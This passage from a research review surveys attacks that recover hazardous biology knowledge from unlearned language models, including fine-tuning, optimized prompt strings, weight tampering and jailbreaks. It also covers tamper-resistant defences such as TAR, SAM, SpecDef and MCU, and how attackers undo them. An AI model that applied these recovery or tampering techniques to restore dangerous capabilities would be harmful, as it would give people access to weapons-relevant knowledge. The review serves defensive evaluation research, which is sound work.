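| After resetting the corrupted layer and retraining | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Ordinary retraining recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost score for written answers, most of which were still a single repeated token. A high recovery share on WMDP therefore shows that the knowledge is in the weights, but an attacker may need to do more to get usable text. In this case, resetting the layer that RMU had corrupted was enough to recover most of the written score.

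### Topic or sentence form

Hu and colleagues thought that related text recovered knowledge because of its subject. After a model was unlearned by gradient ascent, retraining it on background paragraphs in English raised its WMDP accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8%. German paragraphs raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish only to 25.1%. A follow-up, *BLUR* (2025), graded retraining texts by how closely they related to the forgotten material and found that the closest ones recovered the most.

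Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison had been uneven because the sets of text differed in size. A single pass through each set gave the models different amounts of training, and recovery often peaked partway through. When they trained the models for the same amount on every set and counted the best result from each, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even training on "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text, recovered about as much knowledge as training on a description of Harry Potter.

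They propose that sentence form matters more. After unlearning ten TOFU authors, they tried to recover the authors' names by retraining. Questions that asked for other people's full names worked better than other questions about the same ten authors. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is ...") and had affected the names less. When training on similar sentences restored the phrasing, the names came back too. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names much harder to recover. However, these were again fine-tuned facts, which seem easiest to remove.

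This may also partly explain why the T and V test works so well, since T and V share a question format. A shared format can't supply the answers to V, so we can still conclude that they were in the weights. But it does make the attack harder to prevent, because a company that lets customers fine-tune its models can reject training data about pathogens, while harmless questions in the same format as the unlearned ones would be much harder to screen out.

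## Do recovery tests measure what they claim to?

A shared question format can raise a model's score without supplying the fact being tested, such as when a king came to the throne. Other features of recovery tests can also raise scores. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), argued that such side effects leave much of the published evidence inconclusive. Some tests add information to the model, which makes unlearning look worse than it is. Others give different results when the scoring changes, or let models score higher by using patterns in the questions that have little to do with the subject. These objections weaken some earlier results much more than others.

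### Information in the prompt

The adapted prompt search that Łucki and colleagues ran on RMU produced a string of about 100 tokens. Placed before any biology question, it raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information such a string could hold. Zephyr has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 of them can encode

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

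Picking one of four options takes two bits, so listing the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430\ \text{bits}.$$

In principle, then, the string could contain the answers. It would need even fewer bits than this, because random guessing already gets 25% of the questions right. By a standard result in information theory, about 380 bits could be enough to raise that score to 55%.

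But this shows only how much information the string could hold, and where a test's information comes from matters more. The search used six questions, so it had no answers to the other 1,267. It also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model, which knew many of those answers, but only on the same six questions. It is hard to see how an answer key to the rest could have got into the string. The same calculation would also rule out orthogonalization as a test, since a direction for each layer consists of thousands of numbers and could hold far more than 1,500 bits. Yet directions computed from the unlearned RMU model alone recovered about 70% of its lost biology accuracy, and they can't have supplied knowledge that the model didn't have.

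Feng and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized the answers, then used it to optimize a string on seven of the questions. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge. However, the string may also have helped a weak model use knowledge it already had, or made it better at multiple-choice tests. Optimizing a second string without the memorized answers would help separate these explanations.

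Another test by Łucki and colleagues largely avoids the problem. They made small changes to the text of each question, chosen only to avoid triggering RMU's noise and made without using the answers. On the altered questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original Zephyr. The same questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B by up to 29%, although the researchers had not adapted them to that model.

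### Information in the retraining data

The objection is more serious for tests that retrain a model. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Its accuracy on questions it had not seen rose significantly, although it had learned nothing about the authors beforehand. They conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. For example, if authors with Japanese-sounding names were usually born in Japan, a model could learn that rule from some of them and apply it to the rest. Practice with the question format may also have helped.

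This objection doesn't undermine Hu and colleagues' TOFU result, because their control model, which had never been trained on the dataset's fictitious authors, produced none of the missing titles after the same retraining. Their WMDP result is more vulnerable because it had no such control. Deeb and Roger's control on invented facts suggested a few points of unintended learning at most, too little to explain the recovery of most of the lost accuracy on real facts.

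The ETH Zurich fine-tuning test also lacked a control, but a later study provides a close substitute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had removed hazardous biology. Further training on Wikipedia text did not raise these models' hazardous biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an edit related to RMU, in a model that had learned the material. They also trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Each gained only about two points in biology, but both already handled the format well, so a model with less practice might gain more.

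These controls make it unlikely that the RMU model learned roughly 400 answers from ten general biology texts. Feng and colleagues themselves cite the ETH Zurich study as evidence of weak unlearning, though they mistakenly say its 62.4% result came from five retain-set examples, when the five were from the forget set. Ten retain-set examples gave 61.6%, so the mistake barely affects their point.

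Newer evaluations include this kind of control. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, retrains the unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the forget set on the same data for the same amount of training. It counts only the difference between the two models against the unlearning method.

An unlearning method can also do well on retraining tests. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an unlearned model was retrained on two of five forgotten topics. It correctly answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 training steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In the same study, a model unlearned with a version of NPO designed to resist retraining returned to 58% accuracy on its forget set after being retrained on unrelated facts. The first model's low scores could still mean that each topic was hidden separately rather than erased,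 but they show that retraining does not automatically produce right answers.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

WMDP is usually scored by the letter that the model finds most probable. Feng and colleagues compared this with a method that hides the options and measures how probable the model finds the text of each answer:

$$\hat{\ell} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\Pr(\ell\mid p), \qquad \hat{a} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a\in\{a_1,\ldots,a_4\}}\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q)$$

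Here $q$ is the question alone and $p$ is the question with its four lettered options. Dividing by the answer's length, $|a|$, stops short answers from scoring higher just because they contain fewer tokens.

After fine-tuning, the unlearned models regained roughly their original accuracy when scored by answer letter, but not when scored by answer text, where NPO models recovered least. With the adapted prompt string, the RMU model showed a similar gap, scoring 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer.

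The ranking of methods also changed with the task. For each of 100 questions per subject, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest string that would make a model give the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the right letter to the other three, the search succeeded slightly less often with RMU and NPO than with the original model. When the model had to write the answer, the search again succeeded less often with RMU, but it succeeded more often with NPO than with the original model. This reverses the ETH Zurich ranking, in which NPO held up best on most tests.

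The format of the retraining data also matters. A model unlearned on prose recovered from fewer examples when retrained on prose, and one unlearned on questions recovered faster when retrained on questions. Łucki and colleagues had matched the formats, so their figures apply to an attacker who knows how the developer unlearned the model. A tester who doesn't know this might recover less and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

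Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these experiments. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little as possible to what the model knows. They suggest that researchers measure and limit what an attack adds. The second, downstream task awareness, is that researchers should test a model in all the ways people will use it, including writing, and report the results for each format side by side.

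Orthogonalization does well on the first principle, but the ETH Zurich team scored it only by which multiple-choice letter the model picked. Feng and colleagues doubt that a prompt attack shows the model has the information at all if it succeeds only under this kind of scoring. This doubt goes too far when the test doesn't supply the answers, because a model needs some knowledge to recognize the right option, unless the question can be answered without knowing the subject.

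### Shortcuts in WMDP

Many questions in WMDP's biology part can be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20.

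In response, they made two cleaned subsets. The first drops those 405 questions, leaving 868. The second keeps the 1,076 questions that make sense without their answer options, and for these they score each answer by the probability the model assigns to its text. The table gives percent accuracy for five open-weight models.

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | The 1,076 without options |
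|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model by O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Gemma leads the first model by eight points on the full test, but the lead disappears when the options are hidden. The order of the two OLMo-2 versions also reverses. A difference of a few points between two unlearning methods on the full test is therefore weak evidence that one removed more biology knowledge. The cleaned subsets are also biased, because some of the 405 removed questions may have had only one true statement among their options, and recognizing it takes knowledge of biology.

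Shortcuts also change what an unlearned model's score means. RMU and NPO left Zephyr at about 30%, well below the score from always picking the longest answer. The edits must therefore have disrupted its test-taking on biology questions as well as its use of biology. One of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 39.9% on the full test, so a model that lacks much of this knowledge need not score as low as 25%.

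This affects the recovery share, which counts regained test-taking ability as regained knowledge. Suppose Zephyr would also score about 40% without the hazardous knowledge, a rough assumption because the two models differ. Measured from 40%, pruning would have recovered 57% of RMU's lost accuracy instead of 70%, and orthogonalization 21% of NPO's instead of 45%. NPO's recovered scores in the main ETH Zurich comparison were all between 38% and 48%, which shortcuts alone could nearly explain. Orthogonalization restored RMU to 64.7%, which is much harder to explain this way because it matches the original model's score.

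### From right answers to useful help

WMDP questions are multiple choice, but someone trying to build a weapon would need answers without four options to choose from. Łucki and colleagues found it fairly easy to optimize a prompt string that made the RMU model write fluently about hazardous biology, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. They compared 24 such strings and measured the fluency of the replies by perplexity, which is how improbable the text was under the original model. Among strings that gave less than 40% accuracy on WMDP, the more accurate ones also tended to produce more fluent text. Above that level, the most accurate strings did not always produce the most fluent text.

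The altered questions show the same gap between choosing an answer and writing one. On unaltered questions, the RMU model's perplexity on the original model's answers was about 1,600 times the original model's own. The alterations reduced this to about 16 times at best, which is still a large difference for a model that picked the right letter almost as often as the original. Łucki and colleagues warn that graders who look for a cooperative tone or keywords can mistake a fluent wrong answer for a successful attack.

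*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone bypasses its safeguards. Few people can judge whether instructions for making a weapon would work, and researchers rarely have an unprotected model for comparison, so the team made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models to refuse mathematics or biology questions and fine-tuned others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to sound criminal, which triggered the model's existing refusals. To check that odd wording alone did not cause mistakes, they also rewrote the problems with unicorns and potions, and kept only those that the model could still solve.

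They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and calculated

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the jailbreak worked.

The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely. In one test, a jailbreak that uses a second language model to rewrite the question reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from 94% for the unprotected model to about 8%. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy. Neither a jailbreak's success rate nor the difficulty of the problems predicted the tax. Bypassing refusals with fine-tuning or with many worked examples in the prompt largely preserved accuracy, so the refusal training itself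 had not damaged the models.

For open-weight models, the tax therefore protects least against the people with the most access. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, and fine-tuning was among the methods that reduced accuracy least. The result applies only partly to unlearning, because these models had been trained to refuse and their activations had not been scrambled. RMU models can behave differently. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, retraining restored most of the multiple-choice accuracy, but it restored little of the writing ability until they also reset the corrupted layer.

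Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less capability than smaller ones when jailbroken, but newer models show a different pattern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the average loss fell from 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% in the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They advise developers not to count on this loss in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

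### Evaluation in 2026

Several 2026 evaluations test whether ordinary questions miss knowledge that better questions would reveal. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) gives an example from TOFU in which an unlearned model scored 0.999 out of 1 on the standard measure of forgetting, yet gave an author's exact birthplace when someone reworded the question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports a recovery rate from three tests done without retraining: sampling answers at random, repeating key words in the question, and storing the weights at lower precision.

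The first objection can also apply to stronger prompt searches. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote prompts for an unlearned model, kept the best, and improved them over five rounds. On 100 WMDP biology questions, this raised the success rate from 32% to 93% for a model trained to answer "I don't know", and from 25% to 60% for a model unlearned with NPO. It reached only 31% on a model unlearned by gradient difference. The model writing the prompts could see the correct answer, and a question counted as recovered if any of up to 4,220 prompts worked. Some prompts may therefore have steered the unlearned model towards the right letter without drawing on its knowledge. Running the same search on a model that never had the knowledge would show how often this happens.

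Even comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts can be misleading. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) trains one model on invented facts and another without them, then tests how closely unlearned versions of the first match the second. It finds that the usual comparison, which uses questions from training, can give a good score to a method that leaves knowledge behind. Its main evaluation therefore uses paraphrases that were not used in training or unlearning.

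Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend testing to agents in *K-Bench*. Agents are language models that work in steps and use tools such as search. The test looks for a secret piece of personal data in six places, including the agent's reasoning, tool results and final answer. Filtering the secret out of the final answer could leave it word for word in the tool results. When the secret was in the model's weights, none of the twenty published weight-editing methods they tested demonstrably removed it. A method that trains the model to refuse resisted their extraction attempts, but they don't count this as removal.

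The best method also depended on which model was being unlearned, so rankings from a single model are unreliable. Much of the evidence on RMU and NPO for hazardous biology comes from one model, Zephyr-7B.

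## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

By the time Łucki and colleagues published their results, other groups were already building tamper-resistant safeguards, meant to take a lot of data, computing and skill to undo, even for someone who holds the weights. No safeguard can raise the effort needed without limit, because a rich enough attacker could train a hazardous model from scratch. A safeguard's value depends on how much it raises that effort and who can still manage it. Requiring a thousand training examples to undo a safeguard instead of ten would be a large improvement, but it would stop few people who had already decided to tamper.

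### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made the attack part of the training. Several of them had also worked on WMDP. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary unlearning edit. At each step, the training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do worse next time. The objective is

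$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);D_{\text{TR}})\right]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights after a simulated attack on the weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still fails on the hazardous texts $D_{\text{TR}}$. The second term preserves performance on harmless texts, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. Calculating exactly how a change in $\theta$ affects the result of dozens of attack steps would take too much computation, so the program treats each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

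The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make the loss explode during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for high entropy, which means spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With this version, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

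"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested safeguards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks aimed at biology knowledge, most of them 500 steps long. The original model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to 64.9% on average, restoring 86% of the lost score. TAR lowered the score to 28.1%, and the attacks raised it to 35.2% on average, restoring 17% of the loss. TAR also reduced accuracy on the MMLU subjects the model was meant to keep, from 67.3% to 54.7%. Averaged across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, this drop in MMLU accuracy was 10.6 points.

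An average over 26 attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was weaker against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, and against some learning rates outside the range used in the simulations. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) They expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily.

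### Looking for flat ground

TAR simulates whole attacks, which is expensive. A cheaper approach protects the model against any small change to its weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, picture the forget loss as a landscape in which every location is a possible set of weights and low ground means successful unlearning. If unlearning leaves the model in a narrow pit, a short walk in the wrong direction brings the knowledge back. On a wide, flat plain, the same walk changes little. To find flat ground, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize:

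$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The inner maximization looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ to the weights, up to a size of $\rho$. The outer minimization makes the forget loss $\ell_f$ low even after that change, while the retain loss $\ell_r$ protects other knowledge. For small $\rho$, the worst change is simply a step of length $\rho$ straight uphill, so the first term is approximately

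$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_f$ is the slope of the landscape. SAM therefore adds a penalty for steep ground.

Fan and colleagues applied this to NPO on Zephyr-7B and then retrained the models on small samples of the forget set. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, where the original model scores about 64%.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
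|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43 | 30 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63 | 41 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61 | 50 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63 | 55 |

With 20 examples, SAM prevents most of the recovery. With 60, the model regains about three quarters of the lost accuracy, and the advantage over plain NPO shrinks from 13 points to 8. SAM also resisted the adapted prompt search from the ETH Zurich study, which recovered a good deal from plain NPO. But unlearning greatly reduced both models' MMLU scores, to 44% and 42%, compared with 58% for the original Zephyr.

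### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Other methods from 2024 act on activations. Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, generalizes RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful output of any kind. The size of RMU's random target needs careful tuning. The main version of circuit breaking, representation rerouting, needs no target. It makes the activations on harmful text orthogonal (at right angles) to what they were in the original model, so that later layers find nothing familiar in them:

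$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\max\left(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_s,\mathbf{h}_s^{\text{orig}})\right)+c_r\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_r-\mathbf{h}_r^{\text{orig}}\rVert_2$$

$\mathbf{h}_s$ and $\mathbf{h}_r$ are the edited model's activations on harmful and harmless text, and "orig" marks those of the original model. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, and the maximum stops training from pushing it below zero. Training gradually shifts the emphasis from the harmful texts ($c_s$) to the harmless ones ($c_r$).

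On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breaking cut the average rate of harmful replies over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's conversation score on MT-Bench fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. The tests included forcing the opening of a reply and directly altering activations, but not fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model, attacks on its refusals succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% for a version of TAR trained to protect refusals.

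Latent adversarial training has the same min-max form as SAM, except that the worst-case change is to the activations instead of the weights. An automated search looks for a perturbation that brings out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) argues that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so one perturbation can stand in for many different prompts. The method strengthened existing defences against jailbreaks, hidden triggers and the return of unlearned knowledge. In some cases, it also helped against ways of eliciting knowledge that were not used in training.

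### How the defences fared in other hands

Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations of unlearning still assume a black-box attacker. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with access to the model's internals. They used eight methods to unlearn biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six that changed activations or weights. The team included developers of several of the methods, including latent adversarial training, so it had no obvious motive to make those methods look bad. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP biology for the original model and six of the methods, along with each model's conversation score before any attack.

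| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of unlearning and general ability before the attacks, and prompts recovered almost none of the lost knowledge. Tampering still recovered about 90% of the lost accuracy. Latent adversarial training did not make RMU any harder to undo in these tests. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods. Some of their attacks trained models on the hazardous papers themselves, so the models may have learned some of the material anew rather than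 recovered it, though little new learning is likely in 16 steps.

TAR was the exception, but its model struggled to write fluently and could hardly hold a conversation, so it would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else. The original evaluation could have missed this damage because, for hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability only with multiple-choice questions.

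These tests can also help a company that keeps its weights private. For every unlearned model in the table, the best tampering attack recovered more than the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning a model before release to get a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might extract, though the pattern in their data is not guaranteed to hold.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusals rather than unlearned knowledge, so their results are limited evidence about unlearning. Their attacker is more realistic in one respect, because it searches for good settings. For each of 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, they ran a 40-trial search. They kept the most harmful result from the trials that reduced general ability by no more than 10%, and graded compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model's highest score was above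 0.74. Experiments with a 32-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

Five of the 21 models had extra defences, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then applied TAR and six other defences to three models. TAR slightly reduced the average harm on one and had no effect on the other two. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences against fine-tuning can also fail against simpler methods, because a safeguard that works through refusals leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights.

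### Varying the learning rate

TAR's developers had identified learning rates as a weakness. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* by retraining each defended model at five learning rates and counting the steps it took to exceed 60% on WMDP biology. The table covers versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Accuracy before retraining | Result at the lowest learning rate | Fewest steps to 60% at any rate |
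|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60% after 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | about 60% after 300 steps | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 51% after 510 steps | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 46% after 510 steps | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that TAR was almost impossible to break, but at the next rate up the same model passed 60% in about 126 steps. None of the earlier defences in the comparison prevented relearning once the learning rate varied.

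The model without any unlearning scored 48.2%, so some of the gain needed to reach the 60% target must come from the retraining, whether as new knowledge or as practice with the test. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether a method removed knowledge or suppressed it, but it is good evidence on whether the method stops someone from obtaining a model with hazardous knowledge, since that person doesn't care which part was there before.

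### Why slowing an attacker has limits

Rosati and colleagues also explain why defences of this kind might fail in general. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots, so the learning rate has to be small and the training takes more steps. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best standard method of this type needs about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

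steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss. $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, and $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker is trying to reach. A language model's loss isn't bowl-shaped, but the number of steps still depends on the same quantities.

The defender's most practical option is to raise the curvature $L$. Increasing the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ is hard because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. The defender could also try to trap the attacker at a point where every direction increases the loss, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find.

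SAM does the reverse, flattening the loss landscape. A step of a given size then achieves little, but the attacker can safely take larger steps. Rosati and colleagues therefore doubt that simple flattening can work, although they think a subtler form might give some resistance. Their results fit this explanation. SAM slowed relearning at the lowest learning rate, but at the attacker's best rate it made almost no difference, with relearning taking 43 steps compared with 40 for plain NPO.

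A defence called SpecDef raises the curvature without changing what a model does. Suppose a model with two weights computes $y=b\cdot a\cdot x$ with $a=b=1$. Setting $a=1{,}000$ and $b=0.001$ leaves every output the same. But a small change to $b$ now moves the output a thousand times as far as before, and the curvature of the squared error along $b$ is a million times as high, so any normal training step overshoots by a wide margin. SpecDef applies the same idea to a few of the model's weight matrices. It amplifies the directions in which each matrix stretches its input most, then adds layers that cancel the effect.

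General test scores hardly changed. With a large enough multiplier, retraining at every learning rate tried wrecked the model before it could relearn the material. But the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

The defence does not stop an informed attacker either. In the small example, anyone can multiply $a$ and $b$ together and start again. More generally, Rosati and colleagues prove that if a defence has multiplied the stretching by $\alpha$, an attacker can spread that factor over $k$ layers so that each carries only $\alpha^{1/k}$. A factor of a million spread over three layers is only 100 per layer, which removes most of its effect. The attacker needs at most $k-1$ extra layers for each original one, so the overhead grows in proportion to model size. On a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest setting took about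 ten times as many parameters, raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and increased the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

They also prove that, under common assumptions about how networks are built, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. They conclude that an attacker can undo, with similar effort, any defence that works purely by slowing training. The argument doesn't apply to a model that has nothing left to recover, but such a model could still learn the material from new texts.

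### Editing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, looks at which part of the activations an edit changes. Principal component analysis sorts the directions in a model's activations by how much they vary from text to text. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. These are common to many texts, so almost any related training text pushes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the edit along component $k$ that retraining reverses is

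$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T_r$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse by the same amount. Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the general pattern, with retraining often reversing more than 90% of the change along dominant components.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the average activation direction and the top components before it calculates the unlearning loss. Applied to RMU, the forget term becomes

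$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert P_\perp(\mathbf{h}(t))-c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

where $P_\perp$ stands for the subtraction, $\mathbf{h}(t)$ is the activation list for token $t$, and $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is RMU's random target.

The evaluation used Deeb and Roger's method of retraining on some facts and testing on others. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 64.0% on WMDP biology and 65.1% on MMLU. MLP Breaking unlearns by making the output of one part of each layer orthogonal to its original output. CIR, a technique from 2025, removes the dominant components from each training update.

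| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

The result in the last row is far better than any that Deeb and Roger found for facts from pretraining. Retraining recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy, and general knowledge hardly declined. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in biology, though, since MCU on its own lowered the retrained score by only about one point. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to CIR helped more, reducing accuracy after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. The same study found that SAM's benefits were small and inconsistent.

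This result calls for caution because MCU deliberately moves the edit into components specific to individual texts, and Deeb and Roger's test can miss knowledge that an edit hid separately for each fact. The study includes one activation attack designed with MCU in mind, but leaves prompt attacks and lower-precision storage of the weights to future work. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues appeared three months too early to include MCU. A good next test would be to sweep learning rates and retrain on broader biology.

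### Higher cost and prevention

Some newer unlearned models resist casual retraining better. The informal replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fine-tuned six unlearned versions on school mathematics, which has even less to do with biology than the texts in the ETH Zurich study. The RMU version regained 92% of its lost biology accuracy. A version that combined RMU with ILU, a newer technique meant to preserve unlearning through later fine-tuning, regained 61%. The NPO version regained 48% without ILU and 37% with it, but both NPO models wrote incoherent text.

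Defences can also help against weak or accidental tampering. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster failed against the full-strength attack, but it could still be useful to a company worried that customers will accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

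The gains against a deliberate attacker are much smaller than the developers' own figures suggest. In the comparison by Rosati and colleagues, TAR showed the largest gain of the edits in the table, taking 66 steps to break compared with 23 for RMU. For a model of this size, the extra steps probably add only a few minutes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers across the field often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

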